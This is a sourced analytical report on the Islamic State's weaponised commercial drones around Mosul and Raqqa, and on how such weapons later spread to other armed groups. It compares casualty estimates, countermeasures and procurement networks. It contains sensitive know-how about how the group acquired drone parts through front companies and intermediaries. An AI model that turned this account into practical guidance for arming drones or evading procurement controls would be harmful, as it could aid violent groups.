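# The Islamic State's armed commercial drones in Iraq and Syria, and what they show about weapons spreading to non-state groups

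## What the drones did in Iraq and Syria, 2013 to 2017

The Islamic State, also known as ISIS or ISIL, is a Sunni jihadist organisation that grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. In June 2014 it took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and declared a caliphate. It governed a large part of Iraq and Syria for about three years, with its own taxes, factories and army. A coalition led by the United States backed the Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces that retook this territory. The offensive on Mosul began on 17 October 2016. Iraqi troops cleared the half of the city east of the Tigris by late January 2017, attacked the western half in February and completed its capture in July. Most of the public evidence about the group's armed drones comes from those nine months.

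The group mostly flew quadcopters, small four-rotor drones that can hover and are sold in shops, mainly for filming. Its pilots most often used the Phantom, made by the Chinese company DJI, according to *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones* (Brown, Askonas and Allen, 2020). The group also flew fixed-wing drones, which look like small aeroplanes and usually fly farther than quadcopters but cannot hover. It built some of these in its own workshops.

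### The machine's part and the pilot's part

A consumer quadcopter of 2016 had sensors that measured its tilt, height and position, and a small computer that adjusted its four rotors many times a second. This kept the drone level and, if the pilot let go of the controls, held it in place even in wind. A beginner could therefore fly one and get a steady picture.

A human pilot watched the camera feed, steered by radio, decided what to attack and sent the command that released the munition. Fox News described the attacks this way in January 2017, when its correspondent had just spent two weeks with Iraqi units in Mosul. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Rassler (2018), whose *The Islamic State and Drones* is the fullest public study of the programme, knew of no case in which the group used an autonomous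 or even a pre-programmed drone.

Two American officers applied the word "swarm" to the drones over Mosul, but neither describes any link between the drones. A swarm is a set of drones that coordinate with one another by software. A dozen drones over one street, each with its own pilot, can look like one from below. Lieutenant General Michael Lundy, who headed the US Army's Combined Arms Center, said the group had "gone to almost swarm-level capability in a couple of cases". Army Times reported that his centre had staff in Mosul sending back observations, so he was well placed to know how many drones were flying. Chovil, an infantry officer who served in the battle, calls the thirty or so drones over Iraqi troops on one day one of the first tactical swarms in *Air Superiority Under 2000 Feet* (2018). Rassler thinks several members of the group were probably flying the drones by remote control.

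### Scouting, guiding and bombing

The Islamic State used its drones mainly for observation. The group had held Mosul for more than two years before the assault and had blocked streets with wrecked cars and rubble, which pushed Iraqi columns into narrow approaches. Drone pilots watched which approach a column took. Chovil describes mortar teams in direct contact with a pilot, who told them how to correct their fire. The pilots also picked out command vehicles, tanks and bulldozers as targets.

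The drones also guided suicide drivers. Rassler cites reporting that pilots talked drivers through the damaged streets by radio or mobile phone. Coalition jets and large military drones circled above 15,000 feet, but Chovil says they seldom reacted in time to a car bomb that came out of a garage and drove four blocks.

The same cameras recorded footage for propaganda. Some quadcopters also dropped bombs. Colonel Brett Sylvia, who commanded an American advisory unit, told reporters that the munitions were no bigger than a small grenade (AFP, *IS using hobby drones to bomb Iraqi forces in Mosul*, 2017). Pilots sometimes combined these uses. In one sequence examined in Bellingcat's *Death From Above*, a drone's bomb distracts soldiers from a car bomb that is about to reach them.

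The drones' contribution is hard to measure because they also helped direct other weapons. The casualty figures below count only people hit by bombs dropped from drones. They leave out anyone killed by mortar fire that a drone had corrected or a car bomb that a drone had steered. No public source has tried to estimate how many people died that way, but the number could well be larger than the one counted. Car bombs were far more destructive than grenades. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, Sylvia said that half of them caused casualties until Iraqi defences improved, and that the share had fallen to one in six by January 2017.

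### From toy planes to daily bombing

In June 2013, Iraqi authorities seized toy planes when they raided three workshops that made chemical agents. Local press reports said the five men arrested had planned to spread sarin and mustard gas from remote-control helicopters. Rassler counts the raid as the first known discovery of an Islamic State drone, though the press at the time blamed al-Qaeda. He notes later fears of chemical attacks by drone but records no such attack.

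Brown and colleagues write that by 2014 the Islamic State's propaganda videos included footage from reconnaissance drones, and that US Army advisers in Iraq judged that the drone programme was growing fast. In August 2015 coalition forces hit one of the group's drones in Ramadi. Iraqi forces later found forms in Mosul that the group's fighters had filled in during 2015. The forms already had a box to tick for bombing missions.

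The Islamic State's drones caused their first deaths in October 2016. A drone came down near a Kurdish position outside Mosul, and the soldiers took it apart. A bomb that looked like the drone's battery pack killed two Kurdish soldiers and injured two French special forces troops, according to Defense One's *The Drones of ISIS*. Kurdish forces said the group had tried something similar in December 2015.

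Sources disagree about when the Islamic State began dropping munitions from drones. Jamestown Foundation's *Reaping the Whirlwind* dates the first attacks to 2015 and a sharp acceleration to early 2017. Sylvia said in January 2017 that the group had mainly used drones to scout and had recently turned to bombing. Bellingcat points to videos from August and September 2016 that appear to show Hezbollah and the Syrian rebel group Jund al-Aqsa also dropping bombs from drones, but the Islamic State was the first to do so on a large scale.

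In early January 2017 a US Central Command official told Defense One that the coalition had seen about one hostile drone a day around Mosul over the previous two months. On 7 January a Kurdish television crew filmed Iraqi troops under attack from drones that reportedly dropped at least ten explosives in an hour. The group's media office for the Mosul region released its best-known drone film on 24 January, hours after Iraq's prime minister announced the recapture of the Left Coast, the city's eastern half (WITNESS Media Lab's *IS Fighters Showcase Weaponized Drone Amid Ongoing Battle for Mosul* gives the film's date but names the wrong half of the city). By the end of the month Fox News was reporting daily bombardment. Rassler places the peak of the bombing in the spring of 2017. In September US-backed forces in Iraq and Syria reported small drones only seven times, according to Hennigan's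 *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* (2017).

### How many attacks

Rassler estimates that there were between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month across both countries at the peak. Later writers tend to use this figure, and Brown and colleagues give nearly the same range, but the evidence for it is weaker than its wide use suggests. Rassler's footnote cites two articles from February 2017, before the spring he describes. One has a headline about hundreds of strikes in less than a month. The other, the Bellingcat study, counts the strikes in a single video and gives no monthly rate. The range is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

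The most quoted description of the threat comes from General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command. Larter (2017), in *SOCOM commander*, reported a May 2017 speech in which Thomas recalled a day when the Iraqi effort "nearly came to a screeching halt". He said that 70 drones were in the air over 24 hours, with 12 overhead at one point. He dated this to "about five or six months ago", which would mean November or December 2016, but Rassler puts it in early 2017.

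Two accounts from the ground support the later date. Rudaw's *Iraqi army says it has put ISIS drones out of service* (2017) reports an Iraqi commander, Lieutenant General Abdul Ghani al-Assadi, as saying that his men recorded 72 drone sorties on the first day and 52 on the second in the western half of the city, which Iraqi forces entered in February. Chovil also describes a few days at the start of the western assault when drones pinned down the same elite Iraqi force, and says some officers counted more than 30 in a day. All three men may well be remembering the same week. If so, their figures describe one extreme episode, and multiplying 70 by 30 would not give a reliable monthly total. A sortie is a single flight, and one quadcopter with a few spare batteries can make many flights in a day, so 72 sorties may have needed far fewer than 72 drones.

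On a more ordinary day at the February peak, the group flew 10 to 15 drones against Iraqi forces, according to the coalition spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian. FighterSweep's *Payback is a … Iraqi Military Turns the Tables on ISIS* (2017) repeats his remark from USA Today. At that pace, the total for the whole month would be 280 to 420 flights. Rassler's figure for attacks is much lower, but the two are compatible if most flights were for scouting.

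### What the videos can and cannot prove

Bellingcat counted 20 drone strikes in the January 2017 film, while Rassler, apparently describing the same film, mentions nearly a dozen. Bombs land on tanks, and at least one goes through a vehicle's open hatch. Every operational strike appears to come from a hovering drone, although the film also shows a fixed-wing model.

The film is good evidence that a trained pilot could place a small bomb very precisely, but it doesn't show how often pilots did so. The editors chose the clips, and Bellingcat assumes that they left out the misses, so twenty hits might have come from thirty attempts or three hundred. The editors also had no reason to include the many drones that never released a bomb. Fox News reported that Iraqi soldiers fired at drones with rifles and machine guns and brought them down nearly half the time.

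### Killed and wounded

Rassler reports that military officials believed the group's drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people in all. Brown and colleagues, writing in late 2020, count more than 100 Iraqi soldiers killed or wounded and at least 56 Iraqi military vehicles destroyed. They add that the drones had directly killed no American soldiers. By comparison, Rudaw put Iraqi losses in the fight for eastern Mosul alone at 500 or more dead.

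A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten people a day with wounds from drone attacks, which does not fit the other figures. At 100 attacks a month across the two countries, or a little over three a day, every attack would have had to send about three wounded survivors to this one hospital. Part of the gap may be real, because the surgeon was speaking at the height of the bombing and his patients presumably included civilians, whom Brown and colleagues do not count. Part of it may be misattribution, since mortar rounds and dropped grenades cause similar shrapnel wounds, and patients would often not have known which had hit them. His estimate is too imprecise to replace the official tallies, but it is a reason to suspect that they miss many civilian injuries.

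Fear of the drones was widespread. A Mosul resident said in February that nobody could leave the house without checking the sky. A wounded Iraqi major said in The National's *ISIL develops its drone tactics in the skies over Mosul* that the drones came first to scout, then returned with bombs. Soldiers could not advance while they were watching the sky and running for cover, and this hurt the Iraqi army more than the grenades did.

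Sources disagree about how much the drones hindered the Iraqi advance. Chovil calls the Iraqi force "operationally petrified", and Thomas spoke of a near halt. A coalition official told reporters that the drones had pestered Iraqi troops without having a "strategic effect", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ISIS largely cut off in Mosul*. These judgements can all be true, because the paralysis lasted for days in a nine-month battle. The sources' backgrounds and audiences may also explain some of the difference. Thomas was speaking to defence contractors and told his story as a lesson in how fast an enemy adapts. He said that small-arms fire had been the only response available. Of Brown and colleagues, two served in the Army unit that had studied small drones since 2008, and the third was writing its history. They describe American soldiers who had trained against small drones since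 2015 and had some equipment to stop them, whereas the Iraqis at the front mostly had rifles.

### Why the attacks fell away

Jamming had the fastest visible effect. A jammer blocks the radio or satellite signals on which a piloted drone depends, and the consumer models had little protection against it. Chovil's division mounted a counter-drone system on two trucks and drove it behind the Iraqi advance. Within its cone of coverage a drone either flew back towards its operator or hung in place, where Iraqi soldiers could shoot it. He says the system broke the deadlock the day after his unit installed it. Al-Assadi's numbers show the same drop: from 72 sorties and then 52 to 8 once the jammers were working, and then none at all for the five days before he spoke on 7 March. (Whether a drone that needs no radio link would have escaped is a question for the discussion of autonomy.)

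By late April US officials were saying that the threat had been "effectively neutralized", as Michaels put it in *Iraqi forces now attacking ISIS militants with drones in Mosul*. That was true of Mosul at most. In June a fighter with the US-backed Syrian Democratic Forces near Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, told French journalists that two or three drones were overhead every day. He said they had bombed his position three times that morning and that he expected 15 or 16 attacks by nightfall. At that rate his stretch of front alone would have seen over 450 bombings a month, several times Rassler's total for both countries. One soldier's estimate in the middle of a battle may be too high, but American officials confirmed the trend. *ISIS drones are attacking U.S. troops and disrupting airstrikes in Raqqa* (Gibbons-Neff, 2017) quotes them as saying that drones were harassing US special forces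 there and sometimes interfering with their calls for air strikes. The Pentagon was looking to send more equipment. A jammer protects only the ground around it, and there were evidently too few around Raqqa in early summer.

Air strikes worked more slowly and over a wider area. From 7 January 2017 coalition aircraft hit drones, launch sites or workshops every day for at least several days. Over the summer they destroyed depots, machine shops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders whom officials held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing drones. American Forces Press Service's *Strikes Kill ISIS Drone Experts* (2017) reports that strikes near Mayadin in eastern Syria in mid-September killed three more specialists, including the drone developer Abu Salman, and destroyed his workshop. Brown and colleagues argue that such people are the weak point of any improvised weapon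 because their skills are hard to replace.

The manufacturer, DJI, also used geofencing, a software limit on where its drones will fly, to close large parts of Iraq and Syria. This became public in late April 2017. The following month, DJI announced that drones whose owners had not registered online would fly no farther than 50 metres from the controller. Of the explanations for the decline, this one has the least evidence behind it. The drones had disappeared from western Mosul weeks before the news of the no-fly zones, and they were bombing Raqqa weeks after it. Technology writers doubted at the time that software limits would stop a determined user, and the group's home-built aircraft did not run DJI's software.

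The group also lost territory, which probably explains why the programme never recovered. That territory had provided factories, explosives, storage and safe places to train pilots. Once Iraqi forces had surrounded Mosul, the group's fighters there depended mostly on drones they had stockpiled, the coalition official said. Brown and colleagues write that territorial losses made the programme unsustainable. By September 2017 jamming, bombing and lost territory were all affecting the programme, and no source separates their effects.

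### Seven hundred million dollars against a few thousand

Writers on the case often compare what the two sides spent. The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had launched a $700 million crash programme against small drones. Associated Press' *IS using drones, other innovating tactics with a deadly effect* (2017) reported that accounting spreadsheets from a drone workshop in Mosul showed purchases of thousands of dollars a month. Rassler quotes both figures and warns that they cannot yet be properly compared, though he has no doubt that the United States spent more.

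The sums measure different things. The American figure is the budget of a whole programme, whose technology is also meant for use against Iran, China and Hezbollah. Much of the money went on research with uncertain results. When the Pentagon tested contractors' systems against mock enemy drones in New Mexico, it found "most technologies still immature", according to The New York Times' *Pentagon tests technology to fight ISIS drones* (2017). The Iraqi figure is a monthly equipment bill from one site, the largest workshop found up to that point. It excludes other workshops, pilots' pay, munitions and whatever the group's suppliers abroad bought for it.

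A fairer test compares the cost of stopping a drone with the cost of flying one. Estimates of the drone's price range from $200 to $2,000. In 2017 an American general complained about using $3 million missiles to defeat $200 drones, an exchange no army can keep up for long. Brown and colleagues say that the Army soon brought its costs down to a sustainable level with fairly cheap commercial jammers, and that the group responded by turning to larger, more expensive drones before it lost the territory it needed to build them.

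## Captured papers, court files and traced drones

Three sets of evidence partly show how the Islamic State bought or built its drones and got them to Mosul: papers from a building in the city, exhibits from an American terrorism case, and the serial numbers of captured quadcopters. They cover different years and mostly different equipment, so they can't simply be combined into one account.

### Papers from a building in Mosul

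Vera Mironova, a research fellow at Harvard, obtained 21 documents from a former Islamic State building near Mosul University while travelling with an Iraqi army unit. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, published them with an analysis by Mironova, Muhammad al-\`Ubaydi and Don Rassler. Two of the documents are reports on drone flights, eleven are equipment lists or purchase requests, six are receipts or purchase forms, and two are permissions. All appear to date from 2015.

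The three authors believe the papers are genuine because of where and how Mironova got them, what they look like, and the center's experience with many other captured documents. They relied on that experience rather than a forensic test, but evidence from Denmark supports their judgement. Both flight reports carry the name of the al-Bara' bin Malik Brigade, which also appears on a spreadsheet of drone-part purchases that police seized in Copenhagen in April 2014, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Controller* (2020), by the Danish journalist Mette Mayli Albæk and colleagues. The spreadsheet begins in the autumn of 2013, so the brigade was buying parts about two years before the Mosul papers.

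The brigade answered to the group's Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development, whose Aviation Sector produced other papers in the collection. The two flight reports come from different provinces, Nineveh and Saladin, but use the same four-page form. The pilot entered the type of mission, the people involved, the place and the route, went through checklists of equipment and tools, then recorded success or failure and any comments. Two of the six mission types on the form were attacks, "Bombing" and "Explosive Plane". Both reported flights were for training. The forms show that by 2015 the group intended to attack from the air, but not that it had started doing so.

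In October 2015 the governor of another province, al-Jazira, asked the committee to give his aviation brigade "whatever they need from you". The paper treats this as a sign that the programme had some priority. The request also suggests that provinces had their own drone crews and depended on a central office for equipment.

The purchase lists include cameras, memory cards, satellite-navigation units and spare propellers, all mundane items that anyone could order online. Some lists name the hobby retailer HobbyKing, which Rassler treats as a hint, but not proof, that the group bought there. The only aircraft listed are fixed-wing bodies, with no quadcopters. One of the two flight reports describes a fixed-wing drone that flew about eight kilometres from its launch point.

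This limits how much the papers can explain about the bombing of Mosul, because quadcopters did most of it. The group may have bought its quadcopters later or through another office, or the people in this building may have worked only on fixed-wing aircraft. The authors think the 21 papers are a very small fraction of what the programme produced, so they can't show which explanation is right.

They also noticed that two of the fighters named in the papers came from Bangladesh, the only foreign country to appear twice. The center had found just three Bangladeshis in more than 4,500 of the group's personnel records. They acknowledged that this might be a coincidence, but the files of an American court make that seem less likely.

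### Twelve orders in one day

Mohamed Elshinawy, an American living in Maryland, pleaded guilty in August 2017 to supporting the Islamic State and received a 20-year sentence. He admitted taking about $8,700 from the group for an attack in the United States. He bought no drones, but most of the money had reached him through the accounts of a company in Wales, and the prosecutors' exhibits included a chronology of purchases by the company's owner and his associates.

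The company was IBACS, a cluster of IT firms. Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, ran it from Cardiff, with an office in Dhaka. Sujan left for Syria in 2014 to join the Islamic State. From October 2014 to August 2015, he and his associates used two of the IBACS firms and a third British company to order drone parts, rocket parts and counter-surveillance equipment from at least nine sellers.

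On 24 March 2015 Sujan ordered "various drone technology items" from one of these sellers for $1,376.09. He repeated the order with the same seller 11 times that day, sometimes under other names, which would bring the total to $16,513.08. All 12 orders were for delivery to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State then held. Rassler thinks the repetition and the address should have made the seller suspicious, although the sales appear to have been legal.

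Several of Sujan's other orders went to a mobile-phone shop in the same city. *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) traces these orders using sales records, court files and interviews. Its publisher, Conflict Armament Research, is a London-based organisation that investigates where weapons found in war zones come from. A brother of the shop's owner told the organisation's investigators that he had never dealt with Sujan and that the shop had never sold to the Islamic State.

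Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, reports that investigators think the group wanted the parts for a project to counter the American drones that were watching and attacking it. So the parts were probably not meant for bombing. Other orders also fit a counter-drone project. Sujan bought devices for finding hidden trackers, and in May 2015 he paid $18,000 for six motorised mounts that could keep cameras or antennas pointed at a target. Conflict Armament Research also found that a front company had hired suppliers abroad to develop a camera system that would find and follow flying objects, supposedly weather balloons. Its investigators suspect that the group wanted it for an anti-aircraft weapon. They have no evidence that anyone completed the system, and some suppliers became suspicious and pulled out.

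However, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018) lists facts that Elshinawy accepted in his plea, including that Sujan went to Syria to help develop "weaponized drone technology". Elshinawy had little reason to dispute a claim about Sujan's role, since Sujan was dead, and no jury heard it. Still, in August 2015 someone using one of Sujan's company aliases bought plans for a jet engine and asked whether it could power a large model aeroplane, so the same buyers were probably working on attack drones as well. The quadcopter bombing of Mosul was separate from both projects. According to Rassler, the group bought complete commercial drones mainly in a later phase, after Sujan's death.

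A drone strike killed Sujan near Raqqa on 10 December 2015. Within days police had arrested one of his associates in Britain, at least five people connected with the Dhaka office, and Elshinawy. Spanish police say Sobuj rebuilt the business in Spain under a new name and sent drones and parts to Syria. They arrested him on 22 September 2017, the same day that police in Bangladesh arrested 11 people. Public evidence for this later phase comes largely from police statements and newspapers, and is weaker than the evidence for the chronology of Sujan's orders. Conflict Armament Research reports that a court convicted Sobuj in April 2020 of sending money to a supporter in the United States for an attack, which is a different matter from supplying drones.

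### The Danish buyers

Danish police arrested a man that same week for sending drones to the Islamic State. Rassler thought he was probably part of Sobuj's network, but later evidence suggests that he worked for Basil Hassan, a Danish engineer who had joined the Islamic State and helped to build its drone programme. *The Controller* followed the trial in Copenhagen of three men who had bought equipment for Hassan. One of them, a driver arrested in September 2017, is apparently the man Rassler had in mind. *The Controller* could not establish a link between Hassan's buyers and Sujan's.

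Hassan's spreadsheet lists more than $120,000 of model-aircraft parts from autumn 2013 to spring 2014, over seven times the value of Sujan's orders on that day in March. His friends in Denmark received the goods and posted them on to Turkey or Lebanon. The most direct link between a purchase in these files and a battle is a camera sold in Denmark in December 2013, which Danish police and the FBI matched to aerial footage in the group's film of its attack on a Syrian army base at Ain Issa the following August.

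The driver kept buying in 2016 and 2017, spending about $30,000 on drone computers and other parts. During this time, police listened through a microphone in his car, and two salespeople at the drone shop helped the police. The court convicted all three defendants in December 2019. They had denied knowing where the equipment would end up, and an appeal was pending when the article came out.

A reporter also found the man in Turkey who, according to the court, had passed the parts on. The man said he had no need of Danish couriers because drones were on sale in Turkey. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his point is reasonable. The Danish purchases were mostly specialised components, whereas finished quadcopters were on sale in most large cities.

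### From a serial number back to a shop

Investigators traced the quadcopters themselves in the opposite direction, starting with the serial number of a drone captured in Iraq and asking which company had sold it. By 2018 Conflict Armament Research had traced the sale of nine drones, and Damien Spleeters, who ran its work in Iraq and Syria, described the results to Rassler.

In several cases someone had bought the drone in one country and activated it in a second before the group used it in a third. Activation means registering a new drone online with its manufacturer. One buyer ordered a drone through an Indian website in August 2016. Someone activated it that November, apparently in Britain, and it turned up soon afterwards in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq. Rassler warns that the British location may be false, because the user could have disguised where the internet connection came from.

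The 2020 report covers a larger group of 28 quadcopters, which Iraqi forces recovered between December 2016 and September 2019. It identifies the first sellers of seven: two in Kuwait, two in Singapore, and one each in Lebanon, Turkey and Uzbekistan. The trail usually stops soon after the first sale, and how any of the seven reached the Islamic State remains unclear. The distributor in Singapore sold one of the drones in a batch of 150 to a company in Dubai, which said it resold them one at a time, for cash, through a small electronics shop that kept no record of its customers. The Lebanese distributor's records show a sale to an IT company in Baghdad, which denies buying the drone.

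### Sixteen companies in seven countries

Rassler calculates that the group's drones and related equipment came from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. He counts nine sellers from the court exhibits, all of which he places in the United States and Canada, and seven sellers of the traced drones, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. No company appears in both counts.

The number of countries should now be raised to ten. Conflict Armament Research found that Sujan's company had bought a small jet engine from a German supplier and antennas from a British one, and its later traces add Singapore. The 16 companies are those whose goods were bought for the group or ended up with it, so its agents did not necessarily place orders with all of them. The nine sellers in the court exhibits dealt directly with Sujan and his associates, while the other seven sold drones that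 the group eventually used, possibly after the drones had passed through several hands.

Rassler offers three explanations for the lack of overlap. An overlap may exist but not appear in the evidence, since the court exhibits stop in August 2015 and nobody has said publicly whether Sobuj or another later buyer bought any of the nine drones. The group may have changed suppliers, either because conditions changed or to avoid attention. Or it may have used several networks at once. The Danish trial makes this last explanation more plausible, although it does not connect Hassan's buyers to any of the traced quadcopters.

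The lack of overlap between the two sets of sellers may simply reflect the different goods they sold. A Californian supplier of amateur rocket equipment and a Kuwaiti website selling camera drones would have had few customers in common, and even a single buyer working for the group would have needed both. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence for any theory of how the group organised its purchasing.

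### Factories or shops

Rassler goes further and argues that centralised manufacturing allowed the group to scale up its drone programme. He relies mainly on an analogy with the group's rocket and mortar workshops around Mosul, which Conflict Armament Research inspected in late 2016. The organisation found that a central authority set the specifications, collected production figures and had inspectors check the results. Output ran into the tens of thousands, according to The Cipher Brief's *ISIS Is Producing Weapons Like an Industrial State*. Rassler reasons that the group took a similar approach to drones, and cites the flight forms as evidence.

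The analogy fits the drones badly. Making a mortar round requires several workshops to turn raw metal and chemicals into parts that fit together, whereas a Phantom is sold ready to fly. The group added a simple release mechanism and a munition, and Rassler himself writes that the munitions varied widely because its technicians used whatever they had when supplies ran short. That is closer to improvisation than to an assembly line. The flight forms standardised mission reports, which is useful to an air arm but is not manufacturing. Production figures exist for rockets, but no public document gives them for drones.

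The group built some fixed-wing aircraft itself. Conflict Armament Research found parts for models with a wingspan of more than three metres in workshops in Mosul and Ramadi. Kurdish forces, who collected more than 200 drones in Raqqa, showed the Danish journalists some home-made foam ones with space for a bomb. But the aircraft that Conflict Armament Research examined in a Baghdad store included 28 bought quadcopters and only four self-assembled fixed-wing drones. The most ambitious project was a home-built jet engine more than two metres long, which a bomb-clearance team found in Mosul in 2017. Its condition suggests that technicians had tried and failed to start it, and nobody has found an aircraft for it.

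The group could have bought its quadcopters through ordinary trade, without a factory to make them. The Singapore distributor said it was sending the Dubai company about 100 a month at the peak of demand in late 2015 and 2016. Conflict Armament Research could confirm only the one shipment of 150, but even that would have been a substantial fleet. Manufacturing probably mattered more for the munitions, which the group used up with every attack.

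### What needed territory

Rassler calls the group's control of land a critical condition for the programme, and this is clearly true of some parts of it. Workshops, pilot schools and an office that collects forms from several provinces all need places where the police will not come. Holding land along a border also helped with deliveries. A captured report, apparently from the group's border office, describes arrangements with established smugglers to bring goods through the crossing south of Şanlıurfa.

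Buying the drones depended much less on holding territory. Hassan's friends were mailing parts from Copenhagen in 2013, months before the group took Mosul. Conflict Armament Research concludes that the supply chains it studied "were not reliant on territorial control", though many of the goods in its report passed through Turkish border towns into land the group then held. The conclusion is most likely to hold for small, light goods such as drones.

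Such goods are also the hardest to stop, because a single sale looks ordinary. The same phone shop in Şanlıurfa had bought six tonnes of aluminium paste, an ingredient for explosives, which a chemical distributor could see afterwards was a strange order for such a business. Twelve identical orders for drone parts in a day are also strange. But a shopkeeper in Dubai who sold one camera drone to one customer had no particular reason to remember it.

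The purchases also outlasted the bombing campaign. The driver in Copenhagen was still working for Hassan in 2017, after the group had lost Mosul, and he stopped only when he was arrested that September. By then the group could still get parts, but few of its drones were still flying and it was running out of places to use them.

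## Whether other groups followed

At the end of his 2018 study, Rassler predicted that drones like the Islamic State's would appear in other countries and be used by other kinds of groups. He also expected attackers to try new tactics, targets and weapons, and to use several drones at once, including some on land or at sea. He gave no dates or numbers, so the forecasts are easy to confirm and hard to refute. Some of what he described had already happened when he wrote.

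### The first imitators

Iraqi government forces were the first to copy the method. By April 2017 they were using small drones to bomb Islamic State fighters in Mosul. This is the clearest case of copying, because the Islamic State had been bombing these same forces with drones for months.

In October 2017 Mexican authorities arrested four men in Guanajuato, in central Mexico, with a rifle and a commercial drone rigged to drop an explosive. Several drug gangs were fighting over the area, and officials did not say which one, if any, the men belonged to. Rassler calls this a "potential copycat case". Films and photographs of the Islamic State's drones were easy to find online, but nobody has shown that the four men used this material. War on the Rocks traces a series of drone incidents in Mexico from October 2017 to 2021. In July 2018, for example, a police commander in Tecate found a drone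 on his patio with two grenades and a threatening note attached.

### New countries and new kinds of group

By 2025 armed drones had spread far beyond jihadist groups. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). The total includes militias and gangs, so many of the groups are presumably small.

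Criminal groups in Mexico carried out 221 armed drone attacks between 2021 and 2025. Only 27 of these were fatal, and they killed 77 people. The figures come from NCITE, an American research centre on terrorism, and appear in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026). Drone attacks in Colombia rose steeply between 2024 and 2025, from 38 to 149 by ACLED's count and from 61 to 333 by the defence ministry's, as The Guardian reported.

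Armed groups in Africa followed later. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, list 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and July 2026. In the earliest, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped explosives on a militia camp in central Mali. Other counts are much lower. ADF Magazine, for example, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, about three times the number in 2024. The two totals probably use different definitions, and the order in which groups started using drones is more reliable than either total.

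Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the group's branch in Nigeria and around Lake Chad, carried out its first documented armed drone attack on 24 December 2024, against an army base in Borno State. Jamiu (2025), in *Nigeria*, apparently describing the same attack, reports that four drones carried locally made grenades and about five soldiers were injured. On 10 October 2025 ISWAP fighters attacked a base at Ngamdu with rocket-propelled grenades and explosive-laden drones, killing seven soldiers, according to AFP's *Jihadists attack Nigerian army base, killing 7 troops* (2025). On 23 October insurgents struck four positions in north-eastern Nigeria at the same time. They had armed drones and burned a barracks before troops drove them off, according to an army spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Nigerian army repels drone-backed insurgent attacks* (2025). Premium Times' *Nigerian Military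 Confirms Fierce Battles, Says Terrorists Used Armed Drones, RPGs* (2025) names ISWAP as the suspect. In both October attacks the drones supported a ground assault, much as they had in Mosul, and the reports do not separate the harm done by drones from that done by other weapons. ACLED had recorded only ten drone attacks by ISWAP up to March 2026, compared with more than 100 incidents involving JNIM in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026).

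The main user of armed quadcopters in Pakistan is the Tehreek-e-Taliban Pakistan, or Pakistani Taliban. In *Pakistan*, Mohanty (2026) counts 60 quadcopter attacks from January to 12 July 2026, which killed 36 people and injured 178. Police in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa say they stopped another 341 in early 2026. It is often unclear who flew a given drone. Pakistani security forces also use quadcopters against militants, and their strikes have hit civilians too.

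### New targets

Håvard Haugstvedt, a Norwegian researcher, has compiled the longest data series on what non-state groups attack with drones. His *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (2024) updates a 2020 study he wrote with Jan Otto Jacobsen. He searched news reports, incident databases and social media and found 1,122 attacks by these groups with armed drones from 2006 to 2023. Half were aimed at military targets, down from 57 per cent in the 2020 study. The fall may partly reflect a larger share of attacks whose target he could not identify, often because air defences had shot the drone down first.

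The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, did the most to widen the range of targets. They carried out all the recorded drone attacks on commercial ships, 88 per cent of those on civilian airports and most of those on oil refineries and other energy sites. Mexican cartels often attack civilians. In March 2024 one of them, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, carried out 15 drone attacks within 72 hours.

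Rassler also asked readers to imagine the Paris attacks of November 2015 with an armed drone added. Nothing comparable appears to have happened outside a war zone by late 2026. The two deadliest attacks in Haugstvedt's data killed 111 people at a military compound in Yemen in 2020 and at least 89 at a military college in Syria in 2023. Both countries were at war, and the attackers used missiles as well as drones. The closest case outside a war zone is a January 2024 strike on a remote American base in Jordan, which killed three soldiers and injured more than 40. An Iranian-backed militia in Iraq claimed responsibility for the strike.

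Several people have plotted drone attacks. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass) describes a plot against Belgium's prime minister that police uncovered in October 2025, and the case of Skylar Philippi, a right-wing extremist who pleaded guilty to planning to fly a drone carrying explosives into a power station in Tennessee. Dass says that most such plots have failed. *Kuwait foils 'ISIS plot' targeting vital infrastructure and arrests suspect* (Mostafa, 12 August 2026) reported another. According to *ISIS Drones in Kuwait* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), Kuwait's Interior Ministry said that the suspect, a citizen who had joined the Islamic State, had trained in making explosives and drones and had built a drone to strike a vital facility. Both reports rely on the ministry, and no court had yet tested its evidence.

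Arrests are only part of the explanation. A small commercial drone carries a few kilograms at most, and a plotter still has to obtain or make a munition and fit it to the drone. In *The Logic of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and concluded that drones had so far helped terrorists strike precisely and cause disruption more than inflict mass casualties. They expect the obstacles to matter less over time.

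### More drones at once

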